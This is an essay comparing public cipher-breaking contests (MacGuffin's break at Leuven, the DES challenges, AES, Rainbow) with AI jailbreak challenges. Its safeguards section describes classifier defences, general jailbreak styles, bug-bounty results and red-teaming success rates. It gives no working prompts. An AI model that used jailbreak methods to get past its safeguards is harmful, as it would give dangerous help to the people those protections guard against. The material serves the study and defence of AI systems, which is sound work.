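# Public cipher-breaking and public jailbreak challenges: what a fast break shows

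## Why designers invite attack

Cryptographers who design a new cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right secret can read it, often publish the whole design and ask other people to break it. Companies that build AI models now do something similar. They add protections meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, chemical weapons, and then ask outsiders to get past them, sometimes for money and sometimes within a time limit. Neither cryptographers nor AI companies can prove that such a design is secure, so most of what they know about its strength comes from failed attacks.

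### Block ciphers and keys

A block cipher uses a key, a string of secret bits shared by sender and receiver, to turn a fixed-size block of data into another block of the same length and back. *PRPs and PRFs* (Boneh, 2023) defines one as a pair of efficient algorithms, E for encryption and D for decryption. With key K, E(K, m) turns a readable block m into a scrambled block c, and D(K, c) gives m back. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001 and which is now used almost everywhere, works on 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

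Block ciphers of this kind get their strength from repeating a fairly simple scrambling step, the round function. Each round mixes the block with a new piece of key material derived from the main key. AES has 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Fewer rounds make a cipher faster but also easier to attack.

An attacker can always, in principle, break a cipher by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. The designer claims that nobody knows an attack that takes much less work. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, is largely the search for such an attack.

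### Why the proof is missing

One cipher, the one-time pad, has a proof of perfect secrecy. It combines the message with a random key of the same length, which the two parties then throw away. But the textbook chapter *Cryptography* also includes a theorem that perfect secrecy requires long keys. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte this way must first share a gigabyte of key, which is seldom practical.

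A cipher with a short key therefore has to rest on a weaker claim, that breaking it takes too much work. How long that work takes depends on the attacker's hardware. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, 2^60 processor cycles would take nine years on one 4 GHz processor but less than a minute on the fastest supercomputer. Precise claims of this kind are also difficult to prove, according to the slides. A proof would have to cover every possible method of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

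Cryptographers can partly justify trust in some systems with a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve some famous mathematical problem. Trust in the system then depends on the problem being hard, which is itself a conjecture. Cryptographers usually can't do even this for block ciphers. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that a designer tries to remove any structure that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply, and a reduction needs that kind of structure. Structure can also mislead. Aumasson's example is VSH, a hash function (which condenses data into a short fingerprint). Its designers could prove that it had one security property, but it turned out to lack another.

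The remaining evidence for a cipher's security is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. Aumasson speaks of thousands of hours of analysis behind the established designs, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished, so outsiders cannot total the hours. Researchers can learn more about a cipher they cannot break by attacking a version with fewer rounds. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes a July 2026 attack on a 7-round version of AES. It would take 2^89 cipher operations, after the attacker had got the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. Nobody could run this attack, but it gives users firmer evidence than the fact that AES has not been broken, because they can see how many rounds the best published attacks reach and how many are left.

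Such a history can go out of date. The AI model that produced that AES attack, Claude Mythos Preview, had more success with HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours of work, the model found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover the key dropped from 2^64 steps to 2^38. HAWK was not in use anywhere, so no users were harmed, but surviving two years of review had been weaker evidence of its security than it seemed.

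In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They defended the testing that found the weaknesses, saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." An absence of attacks may only mean that nobody has looked. Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, makes the same case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She argues that confidence should rest on how well systems withstand scrutiny and change in response to it.

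### Why the attackers have to be strangers

A designer's own failure to break a design is very weak evidence that it is secure. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he cannot break himself. As early as 1864, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage remarked on how strongly people who dabble in ciphers believe in their own.

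Hiring an expert to review a cipher helps less than a designer might hope, because such a review "can only prove insecurity; it can never prove security" (Schneier 1999). Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and later broke the third. The fourth survived the full 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought him in some ways worse off than before, because the algorithm's flaws were no longer obvious and he now had a written analysis to show buyers.

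Schneier credited the cycle of breaking and repairing with most of the good systems in use. His example was IPsec, a protocol for securing internet traffic, which a committee designed in the open while many outsiders attacked it. The difference was how many people attacked the design and for how long. A single company cannot buy that much attention, but it can publish a design that other people find worth attacking.

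### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have had a reason to publish their ciphers since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. Some of the rules are now dated, but the second has lasted. It requires that the system cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon's shorter version was "the enemy knows the system." *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else is treated as public knowledge.

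The reason for the rule is that any secret can leak. A system should therefore have few secrets, and its users should be able to replace them easily. Two correspondents can change a key in seconds, but a manufacturer that has built an algorithm into millions of phones may need years to change it.

Under the principle, designers need only assume that the enemy has the design. They could do that and still keep the design secret, but they would lose the outside analysis. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) lists half a dozen systems, including the DVD cipher, that analysts broke within months of the designs becoming public, although some had been in wide use for years. Few academics had wanted the tedious job of reconstructing a secret algorithm from a product, so those years of use had not tested the designs.

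Some designers publish a cipher mainly so that others will study it. Blaze and Schneier presented theirs in *The MacGuffin Block Cipher Algorithm* (1994) "primarily as a catalyst for discussion and analysis" and encouraged attacks on it.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A large language model answers whatever a user types, and it may have learned things from its training data that would help someone do serious harm. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that stop a released model from giving harmful help. Training comes first, and Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons. Monitoring can identify users who repeatedly trigger the filters, and access rules determine who may use the model and for what.

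The filters are often classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff list the classes of content the model may and may not produce, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and recipes for mustard gas (not allowed). Claude then generates many example requests and answers from that list. The team varies the examples by translating them and imitating the style of known attacks, and trains one classifier to read what users send and another to read what the model sends back.

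A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others disguise its style. The attacker needs only the text box that every customer has.

Nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreaks left. The number of possible prompts is practically endless, and engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they have no specification to check it against. "Harmful" also has no exact definition, whereas a recovered cipher key is either right or wrong. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

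Companies can measure how often known attacks work. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a model from late 2024. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But Anthropic based the prompts on attacks it already knew or could imagine. Although it has better tools than Schneier's amateur, who can't break his own cipher, its test has the same limit. A person who notices what the classifier blocks and adjusts the next attempt may find an attack that none of the 10,000 prompts covered.

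A model could also resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of the defense's drawbacks. An early prototype of these classifiers refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic reported that the later version produced 0.38% more refusals on ordinary traffic, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

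Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to a guarded model, because the model has no key, a small secret that all the security depends on and that the owner can change after a leak. Companies also generally keep their classifiers private, so an attack through the text box may fail partly because the attacker doesn't know how the classifiers work. A company that runs its own model does have one advantage over cipher designers, because it can retrain and replace a classifier without asking its users to change anything.

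### Red-teaming, bounties and challenges

In red-teaming, a system's owner pays or invites people to attack it, to find flaws before an enemy uses them. The attackers may be the owner's own staff, a specialist firm or a government institute. Anthropic thanks two firms, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and the UK AI Safety Institute for red-teaming prototypes of its classifiers.

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic ran one before it published its classifier work, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a class of forbidden requests, and tested for one with ten such requests. No participant found a method that worked on all ten.

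A public challenge is an open, time-limited invitation to break a system under published rules, with or without a prize. The rules set what attackers may see, what counts as success and who decides. Cryptographers have long been wary of prize contests. Schneier asked whether ten people spending 100 hours each on a contest amounts to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things.

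His worry was about systems that survive, but others are broken quickly. Cryptanalysts broke MacGuffin at the workshop where its designers presented it, and Anthropic's week-long jailbreak challenge of February 2025 had a winner before it ended. A break within days may show that the design was weak or that the process worked, or its speed may mean little.

A fast break may mean that the design was weak and that a sounder one would have held out longer against the same attackers. It may also mean that the process worked, since the designers wanted to learn of flaws early, while a break could do little damage. Or the speed may mean little, because it depends as much on the number and skill of the attackers, the rules and the judging as on the design.

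## The MacGuffin cipher and its break at the same workshop

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories and Bruce Schneier of the consultancy Counterpane Systems named a block cipher MacGuffin, after the term for the thing everyone in a Hitchcock film is chasing, whose identity hardly matters. They were interested in a new way of arranging a cipher's rounds, and they built MacGuffin to give analysts a complete example to attack. Two analysts broke it about two weeks after Blaze announced it.

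### The design

MacGuffin is a Feistel cipher, a type that Horst Feistel of IBM introduced in the early 1970s. A Feistel cipher splits the block into two parts. Each round runs one part, together with some key bits, through a scrambling function and XORs the output with the other part. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so XORing the same value in twice restores the original. A receiver who has the key can therefore undo the round by recomputing the function's output from the unchanged part and XORing it in again. This never requires running the function backwards, so the designer can make it as complicated as he likes.

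The best-known Feistel cipher is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. It cuts a 64-bit block into two halves of 32 bits and has 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. Blaze and Schneier kept the 64-bit block but made the two parts unequal, so that in each round 48 bits determine how the other 16 change. They called this a generalized unbalanced Feistel network. MacGuffin treats the block as four words of 16 bits, and one round goes as follows:

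1. XOR the three right-hand words with 48 bits of key material.
2. Send the resulting 48 bits, six at a time, into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which returns two bits.
3. XOR the 16 bits that come out into the leftmost word.
4. Move the leftmost word to the right-hand end, so that the next round changes a different word.

Four rounds change every word once. The standard version has 32 rounds, twice as many as DES, because each round changes half as many bits. Each word therefore changes eight times, as each half of the block does in DES.

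The S-boxes matter most to an attacker because they are the only step in a round that simple algebra cannot describe. Blaze and Schneier took MacGuffin's S-boxes from DES. A DES S-box takes six bits and returns four, but MacGuffin needs only 16 bits a round from its eight S-boxes, so the designers kept only the first and last output bits of each. For example, 1110 in the DES table becomes 10 in MacGuffin's.

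A setup procedure expands the 128-bit key into the 1,536 bits that the 32 rounds use. The procedure runs the cipher 64 times. Blaze and Schneier deliberately made it slow to discourage attackers from guessing badly chosen keys.

The designers described themselves as conservative in most of the design and confined the novelty to the unequal split. They hoped that the many similarities to DES would lead people to analyze the differences. The similarities also let an attacker start from everything cryptanalysts had learned about DES in 17 years, including two powerful attacks from the previous few years.

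### An invitation, with no contest

Blaze and Schneier mainly wanted to start a discussion, but they also believed that MacGuffin might prove a practical, high-security alternative to DES. They supplied optimized code that encrypted about 1.5 million bits a second on a 486 processor, compared with 2.1 million for a reasonable DES program. Still, they would not recommend the cipher for sensitive data before much more discussion and analysis. They invited attacks on unbalanced networks in general as well as on MacGuffin.

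Blaze and Schneier offered no prize for breaking MacGuffin, set no deadline, wrote no rules about what would count as a break and appointed no judge. At the time, however, Schneier was refereeing a contest to attack Blowfish, another of his ciphers. *Dr. Dobb's Journal* had announced the contest in April 1994 alongside his article *The Blowfish Encryption Algorithm*, which presented the cipher. The editors offered $750, $250 and $100 for the best attacks received by 1 April 1995. They accepted partial results and attacks on simplified versions, but decided against publishing an encrypted message for readers to crack because they thought that would be too difficult.

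*The Blowfish Encryption Algorithm* (Schneier, 1995) reports that the Blowfish contest drew five entries in a year. John Kelsey broke a version with three of the 16 rounds. Serge Vaudenay analyzed a simplified variant in which the attacker knows the S-boxes, which Blowfish normally derives from the key. His attack on r rounds needs 2^(8r+1) chosen messages. It fails at eight rounds because it would need 2^65 messages, and a 64-bit block has only 2^64 possible values. Nobody broke the full cipher. The prizes probably explain little of the contrast with MacGuffin, since Blowfish has large S-boxes that change with the key, while MacGuffin's are small, fixed and public.

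The time taken to break MacGuffin is counted from early December 1994, when the public first heard of the cipher, although the code in the design paper is dated 3 October. Blaze (1994) announced it in *Paper available on new cipher*, a message sent to the Cypherpunks mailing list late on the evening of 1 December, US Pacific time (2 December in Europe). He gave an address from which anyone could download the paper and asked for comments and analysis. He and Schneier were due to present it later that month at a workshop in Leuven, Belgium.

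The workshop ran from 14 to 16 December, according to its proceedings, *Fast Software Encryption* (Preneel, 1995). Vincent Rijmen and Bart Preneel, both of the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, had an attack ready by then. They had between 12 and 14 days from the announcement. Schneier's *A Pair of Cryptography Conferences*, in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reported that the algorithm "was broken at the conference".

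The 12 to 14 days are best read as a minimum, because Preneel may have seen the cipher earlier. He edited the proceedings, and an editor may see a paper before the public does. If he read MacGuffin as a submission in the autumn, the break took weeks or months, and it is famous for its speed partly because the attack and the cipher appeared at the same event.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

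Rijmen and Preneel used differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had published a few years earlier and applied to DES. The attacker needs the key's owner to encrypt pairs of messages that the attacker has chosen to differ in a few selected bits. He then studies how the difference changes through the cipher.

The method works with differences because XORing the same key bits k into two blocks x and y in a round leaves their difference unchanged: (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The two copies of k cancel, so an attacker who knows nothing about the key still knows the difference exactly. He can also work out with certainty how moving bits around and XORing words together affect a difference.

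Only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty. If two inputs to an S-box differ, the difference between the outputs depends on the inputs themselves, which the attacker doesn't know. But he has the S-box's table, so for a given input difference he can go through all 64 possible inputs and count how often each output difference occurs. Some occur much more often than others.

He then joins such steps into a characteristic, a round-by-round route for a difference from the plaintext to somewhere near the end of the cipher. Its probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a characteristic has probability p, about one pair in 1/p follows it all the way, and cryptanalysts call that a right pair. A cipher resists the attack if every characteristic is so improbable that nobody could collect enough pairs.

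The attacker uses right pairs to recover the key, starting with the last round. He knows what difference a right pair should have shortly before the end. He guesses the six key bits that feed one S-box in the last round, uses them to undo that part of the round, and checks whether the expected difference appears. A wrong guess produces it only by chance, so he can identify the right guess after trying a few right pairs. Once he has the key bits for the whole last round, he can undo that round and attack a cipher that is one round shorter.

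An attacker who works back in this way never needs to find the original 128-bit key. The expanded key is enough to decrypt everything.

### Rijmen and Preneel's attack

The hard part is finding a good route among an enormous number of possible ones. Mitsuru Matsui had recently published a search method for DES. It extends a route one round at a time and abandons it once no continuation could beat the best complete route found so far. Rijmen and Preneel applied this search to MacGuffin.

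They found a pattern that repeats every four rounds with a probability of about 1 in 149. Readers can check this figure using the tables that Blaze and Schneier printed. The pattern starts with two blocks that differ in just three bits, one in each of three words. If those bits are chosen correctly, the wiring sends all the differences that enter a round's function to the same S-box, which quite often returns the same output for both blocks. The leftmost word then picks up no new difference. After this happens in four consecutive rounds, the three differing bits are back where they started.

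| Round of the pattern | Differing bits entering the function | S-box they reach | Inputs (of 64) for which the output is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | S3 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | S8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | S5 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 | S1 | 16 |

Multiplying the four fractions gives 112,640 / 16,777,216, which is 1 in 149.

These chances are high because Blaze and Schneier had cut each S-box's output from four bits to two. A DES S-box has 64 inputs and 16 possible outputs, so four inputs share each output, and two different inputs chosen at random give the same output 3 times in 63, or about 5% of the time. With two output bits there are only four possible outputs, so 16 inputs share each one, and two different inputs agree 15 times in 63, or 24% of the time. The wiring also weakened the cipher. MacGuffin sends each bit to exactly one S-box, which makes it easier to confine a difference to one box than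 in DES, where some bits feed two neighboring boxes.

Six repetitions of the pattern cover 24 rounds. Rijmen and Preneel's best route over 27 rounds had probability 2^-47.9, or about one in 260 trillion. They compared this with the best route through 13 rounds of DES, which has probability 2^-47.2. One DES round changes as many bits as two MacGuffin rounds, so the two routes cover similar shares of their ciphers. The probabilities are close for different reasons. In the DES route, S-box inputs differ in only six of the 13 rounds, but only one pair in 234 gets through each of those rounds. In the MacGuffin route, S-box inputs differ in every round, and on average more than a quarter of the pairs get through.

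Rijmen and Preneel conclude in their abstract that MacGuffin is as vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis as DES, though by the numbers it is very slightly less vulnerable.

The 27-round route left five rounds to deal with. To cover one of them at the start, the attackers grouped their plaintexts into structures, sets of eight that each yield several useful pairs. In that first round a single S-box receives differing inputs, and the attackers couldn't predict two bits of its output difference. Each structure therefore combined all four settings of the two plaintext bits affected with both versions of the other three words. Whatever the S-box does, four pairs among the eight plaintexts leave the first round with the desired difference. The route then extends through round 28. The attackers still had to filter the ciphertexts for pairs that could have followed it, and peel off the last round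 as described above.

All of these figures assume that the rounds behave independently, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. In MacGuffin, two of the three words that enter one round's function also enter the next round's. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in 1996 that such overlaps complicate differential attacks on unbalanced networks, and that for some keys a route may work much better or much worse than the product indicates. Nobody could have settled whether the assumption held by running the full attack in 1994.

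Rijmen and Preneel also tried linear cryptanalysis, Matsui's attack on DES. The attacker looks for an XOR of certain message, ciphertext and key bits that equals 0 slightly more or less than half the time, and uses many messages to detect the imbalance. Against MacGuffin this would need 2^58.6 plaintexts, several hundred times as many as the differential attack. Matsui needed about 2^43 against DES, so MacGuffin was far stronger against linear cryptanalysis than the cipher it was modeled on.

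All of the methods were known before December 1994, and Rijmen and Preneel were already familiar with them. Their second paper in the workshop's proceedings is on better differential characteristics for attacking hash functions built from block ciphers, and it uses variants of DES as examples. They had spent months on differences in DES-like ciphers when they received MacGuffin, a new DES-like cipher, with its source code. If Blaze and Schneier had published a less familiar design, Rijmen and Preneel might have needed much longer to break it, even if it was no stronger.

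### What the attack would have cost

Nobody carried out the attack, because it would take roughly 2^49 chosen plaintexts to produce each expected right pair. A route with probability 2^-47.9 needs about 2^47.9 pairs to produce one right pair. Each structure of eight plaintexts supplies four usable pairs, so each pair requires two plaintexts.

A block has 64 bits, or 2^6, so 2^49 blocks hold 2^55 bits, about 4.5 petabytes. At the 1.5 million bits a second that Blaze and Schneier measured,

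2^55 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 760 years.

The attacker would have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing without ever changing the key. One right pair isn't enough to identify key bits reliably, so the real figure would be several times higher. With faster hardware, running at a gigabyte a second, the same 2^49 blocks would take 52 days, but the attacker would still need 4.5 petabytes encrypted under one key.

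So the break was an academic one. With a 128-bit key, MacGuffin should have taken about 2^128 trial encryptions to break, but Rijmen and Preneel's attack needed only around 2^49 plaintexts. That was enough to end its prospects as a replacement for DES. In practice, MacGuffin's users would have been in no more danger than the banks using DES at the time, and arguably in less. *Recent Developments in the Design of Conventional Cryptographic Algorithms* (Preneel, Rijmen and Bosselaers, 1998) called the differential and linear attacks on DES unrealistic because they needed so many plaintexts. The realistic way to attack DES was to try its 2^56 possible keys until one worked. Schneier mentioned a recent design for a million-dollar machine that could recover a DES key this way in 3.5 hours, but such a machine would have been useless against a 128-bit key.

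In another talk at Leuven, Eli Biham and Paul Kocher presented a practical attack on the encryption in PKZIP, one of the most widely used compression programs for personal computers. The attack needed a few hundred bytes of known text and a few hours on a PC. PKZIP's users had good reason to stop relying on its encryption that week. The MacGuffin break called for no such warning because the cipher had no users.

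### What became of the idea

Schneier took the result cheerfully, writing that he and Blaze were hopeful that the underlying theory was still sound and promising to be back with "MacGuffin II". He also declined to recommend any of the algorithms proposed at Leuven or at the previous workshop in Cambridge, even the unbroken ones. He might trust one after it had gone a few years without a successful attack.

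In February 1996, Schneier and John Kelsey, who had attacked three rounds of Blowfish in the magazine's contest, presented a general theory of unbalanced Feistel networks at the next workshop in the series. In their paper, *Unbalanced Feistel Networks and Block Cipher Design*, they studied how a network's shape affects its security when everything else stays the same.

Their argument starts from two rates. In a network where s bits of an n-bit block control the change to t others, the rate of diffusion is at most s/n and measures how often a bit can affect other bits. The rate of confusion is at most t/n and measures how often a bit is changed. They proved that, for regular designs like MacGuffin, a differential attack must deal with differing inputs to the function in at least s/n of the rounds, and a linear attack must find an imbalance in at least t/n of them.

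Each round of DES uses half of the block to change the other half, while each round of MacGuffin uses 48 of the 64 bits to change the other 16. A differential path through all 32 rounds of MacGuffin must therefore have differing inputs to the round function in at least 24 rounds, compared with at least eight for the 16 rounds of DES. For linear attacks, the corresponding minimum is eight rounds in both ciphers. If the round functions were equally good, an unbalanced network like MacGuffin's ought to resist differential attacks better than DES does.

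Yet the differential attack broke MacGuffin. The theorem sets a minimum number of rounds in which the attacker must rely on chance. Rijmen and Preneel had to rely on it in every round, which is more than the minimum, but the S-boxes gave them at least a one-in-four chance each time. Schneier and Kelsey blamed the contents of the S-boxes and their size, six bits in and two bits out. They also warned that a high rate of diffusion does not protect a cipher whose round function is weak against differential attacks.

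This explanation comes from one of the cipher's designers, who had an interest in defending the idea, but the published tables support it. An S-box with only four possible outputs almost inevitably gives the same output for many different inputs. The unequal split is still partly responsible, though. Blaze and Schneier kept only two output bits from each of the eight S-boxes because the combined output had to fit a 16-bit word. To keep the same split with better S-boxes, a designer would have had to replace the DES tables altogether, for instance with fewer, larger ones.

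Schneier and Kelsey suspected that some ratio of s to t was best against each kind of attack, but they could not say what it was. They also wondered whether a cipher might alternate rounds of opposite shapes, some to stop differential attacks and some to stop linear ones. Two years later Preneel and colleagues, including both of MacGuffin's attackers, surveyed about twenty ciphers and hash functions and found no basis for naming a best overall structure. They noted that an unbalanced network may spread changes faster but let a processor do less in parallel.

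This structure was widely used before it had a name. Schneier and Kelsey showed that the hash functions MD4, MD5 and SHA are built around unbalanced networks, in which a large part of the block changes a small part. In SHA, 128 bits operate on 32 over 80 rounds. This is evidence that experienced designers liked the structure, but hardly evidence that it is safe. Hans Dobbertin presented an attack on MD4 at the same 1996 workshop, and Schneier (1996) recorded in *Report from Fast Software Encryption Conference* that audience members bet on when a similar attack would break MD5.

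MacGuffin's closest relative among block ciphers is SM4, which the Chinese government published in 2006 for use in wireless networks and later made a national standard. Its block is twice the size of MacGuffin's, with four words of 32 bits. In each of 32 rounds it changes one word by a function of the other three, exactly as MacGuffin does, but the function is quite different. SM4 first XORs the three words and the round key together, then applies S-boxes that map eight bits to eight bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. A difference can still vanish, but only if the differences in the three words cancel in the XOR, before they reach the S-boxes. The split that Blaze and Schneier proposed in 1994 is therefore now part of a cipher in everyday use, with S-boxes that lack the fault Rijmen and Preneel exploited. The likeness doesn't prove that SM4's designers borrowed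 anything from Blaze and Schneier.

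## Three ways cryptographers use public attack

Blaze and Schneier published MacGuffin to find out whether an idea was sound. Cryptographers also invite attacks to measure how much effort a known method of attack takes, and to choose a standard from rival designs. A quick break means something different in each case, although people tend to call all three "contests".

Designers who release an experimental cipher welcome any result, and they lose little if one arrives within days, as long as nobody depends on the cipher. The US National Security Agency published its Skipjack block cipher in June 1998 because it wanted a software version of its Fortezza encryption system, which it could not have while the cipher stayed secret (Schneier, 1998, *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*). By contrast with an experimental cipher, Skipjack was already used in the government's Clipper chip, so a serious flaw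 would have been a problem for the owners of existing hardware.

### What it cost to break DES

The realistic way to break DES was still to try its keys, about 72 quadrillion of them. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold competing ciphers, offered $10,000 to the first person to break it. Entrants knew the full algorithm and had the encrypted message and its opening words, "The unknown message is:". Judging was easy because only the right key would turn the rest of the message into English.

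The winning team, DESCHALL, recruited volunteers over the internet and gave each computer a share of the keys to test, as its members describe in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*. RSA then repeated the contest three times.

| Contest | Solved | Time | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DES challenge | June 1997 | 140 days from launch, about 90 from the start of the search | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers |
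| DES Challenge II, first round | February 1998 | About 40 days | Volunteers' computers, organized by distributed.net |
| DES Challenge II, second round | July 1998 | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
| DES Challenge III | January 1999 | 22 hours 15 minutes | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

The purpose-built machine belonged to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, and cost less than $250,000. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, it had 29 boards of 64 custom chips each, with an ordinary PC to coordinate them. EFF worked with distributed.net for the last contest (EFF, 1999).

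RSA designed the later contests to track the falling time needed to break the cipher. Under the rules that McLellan (1997) posted to a mailing list, a winner who took between 25% and 50% of the previous winner's time got $5,000, and one who took between 50% and 75% got $1,000. Anyone slower got nothing. RSA set the first time to beat at 90 days, although DESCHALL had won 140 days after the launch. In a note that McLellan passed on, Burt Kaliski of RSA explained that volunteers had joined DESCHALL gradually, and that the same group at full strength from the first day would have finished much sooner.

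A search can also end early or late by luck. DESCHALL found its key after trying 51.8% of the possibilities, close to the average, according to Clayton's Cambridge web page comparing such efforts. The 1999 winners were luckier. They were testing 245 billion keys a second when they finished, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. Even if they had kept up that speed for the whole 22 hours and 15 minutes, they would have covered only 27% of the keys. A search at that speed takes 41 hours on average and 82 at most. The speeds are therefore a better measure of progress than the winning times. DESCHALL averaged 4.8 billion keys a second, about a fiftieth of the 1999 winners' final speed.

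Cryptographers had predicted most of this. The million-dollar DES-cracking machine that Schneier had mentioned was Michael Wiener's 1993 design. Clayton reports that a smaller version was estimated to cost $500,000 to develop and $100,000 per machine, and would find a key in 35 hours on average. It would have tested about 290 billion keys a second, slightly more than EFF's hardware and the 100,000 PCs managed together. The contests taught experts little about DES that they hadn't already worked out on paper, but a recovered key was much harder to dismiss than an estimate.

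Even a cipher with no design flaws would have been broken as quickly as DES was in the public challenges if it had a 56-bit key and ran at the same speed. The remedy was a longer key, as the DESCHALL team advised.

Sponsors still run contests of this kind. Technology Innovation Institute's *The TII McEliece Challenges* offered $75,000 for solving instances of the problem behind McEliece, an encryption system from 1978. The stated purpose was to understand how hard the problem is. Such contests measure the time and machinery needed for a solution, and users learn from a fast one that they need a larger key or a larger version of the scheme.

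### AES

The message the 1999 winners decrypted read "See you in Rome (second AES conference, March 22-23, 1999)". By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets encryption standards, was looking for a replacement for DES. It called for designs in 1997, accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and cut them to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, which became AES. Vincent Rijmen, who had helped break MacGuffin, designed Rijndael with Joan Daemen.

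The AES candidate MAGENTA fared much as MacGuffin had. Deutsche Telekom presented it at the first AES conference in August 1998, and cryptographers in the audience, including designers of the rival candidates Serpent and Twofish, found an attack during the meeting. The attack was academic, but NIST had 14 other candidates and no reason to keep a cipher with a known flaw. In a competition, a fast break like this removes a weak entry with little effort. It shows little about the remaining entries, except that capable people are examining them.

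Cryptographers have kept attacking AES in the quarter-century since. By 2000 they could attack seven of the ten rounds of its 128-bit version, and no attack on more rounds has yet been more than a small factor faster than trying every key. The AI-found attack of July 2026 is 200 to 800 times faster than the older seven-round attack it improves on, because it skips a guessing step, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

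### Rainbow's slow decline

NIST's next large competition sought replacements for the public-key systems that let strangers agree on a key or verify each other's signatures online, because a big enough quantum computer would break them. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) give the timeline in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. NIST asked for proposals in December 2016 and received them by November 2017. Of 69 candidates in the first round, 26 reached the second, and 15 reached the third as finalists or alternates. In July 2022 NIST chose four algorithms and kept four others under study. It chose one of those four others, HQC, in March 2025.

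Two well-regarded candidates were broken in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme that Ding and Schmidt proposed in 2005, was one of three finalists for signatures. Analysts had worked on it and its predecessors for some years, and progress seemed to have stopped after 2008, but it resumed once Rainbow entered the competition. New results during the second round led the designers to enlarge the scheme slightly. In October 2020, Beullens (2020) announced in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT* an attack that cut the security of Rainbow's three versions by 20, 40 and 55 bits. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so losing 20 bits cuts it by a factor of about a million. The designers replied that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements.

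Sixteen months later Beullens found something much worse. A Rainbow secret key conceals a set of vectors that the public formulas all turn into zero, and an attacker who finds one of them can strip away the scheme's outer layer. Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, picks a vector at random and uses it to reduce the search to a much smaller system of equations. About one pick in 15 works. Testing each takes a laptop 3 hours and 32 minutes, so the average attack takes

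15.06 × 3.53 hours ≈ 53 hours.

That figure is for the smallest version from the second round. The enlarged version in the final round would take about 2^8 times as long, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop, and much less on a cluster of computers. The attack was still impractical against the two larger versions. Still, Rainbow's smallest version was supposed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key.

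### SIKE's sudden collapse

SIKE, a key-agreement scheme, had a much cleaner record. It grew out of SIDH, which Jao and De Feo proposed in 2011. *The Case for SIKE*, a 2021 paper by SIKE team member Craig Costello, opens with a section headed "A decade unscathed". Costello admits to a strong partisan bias, but the record he describes was real. Better attacks had weakened other famous problems in public-key cryptography within their first ten years. Researchers had found SIKE's problem harder to solve than its designers first claimed, so the team had made its keys smaller.

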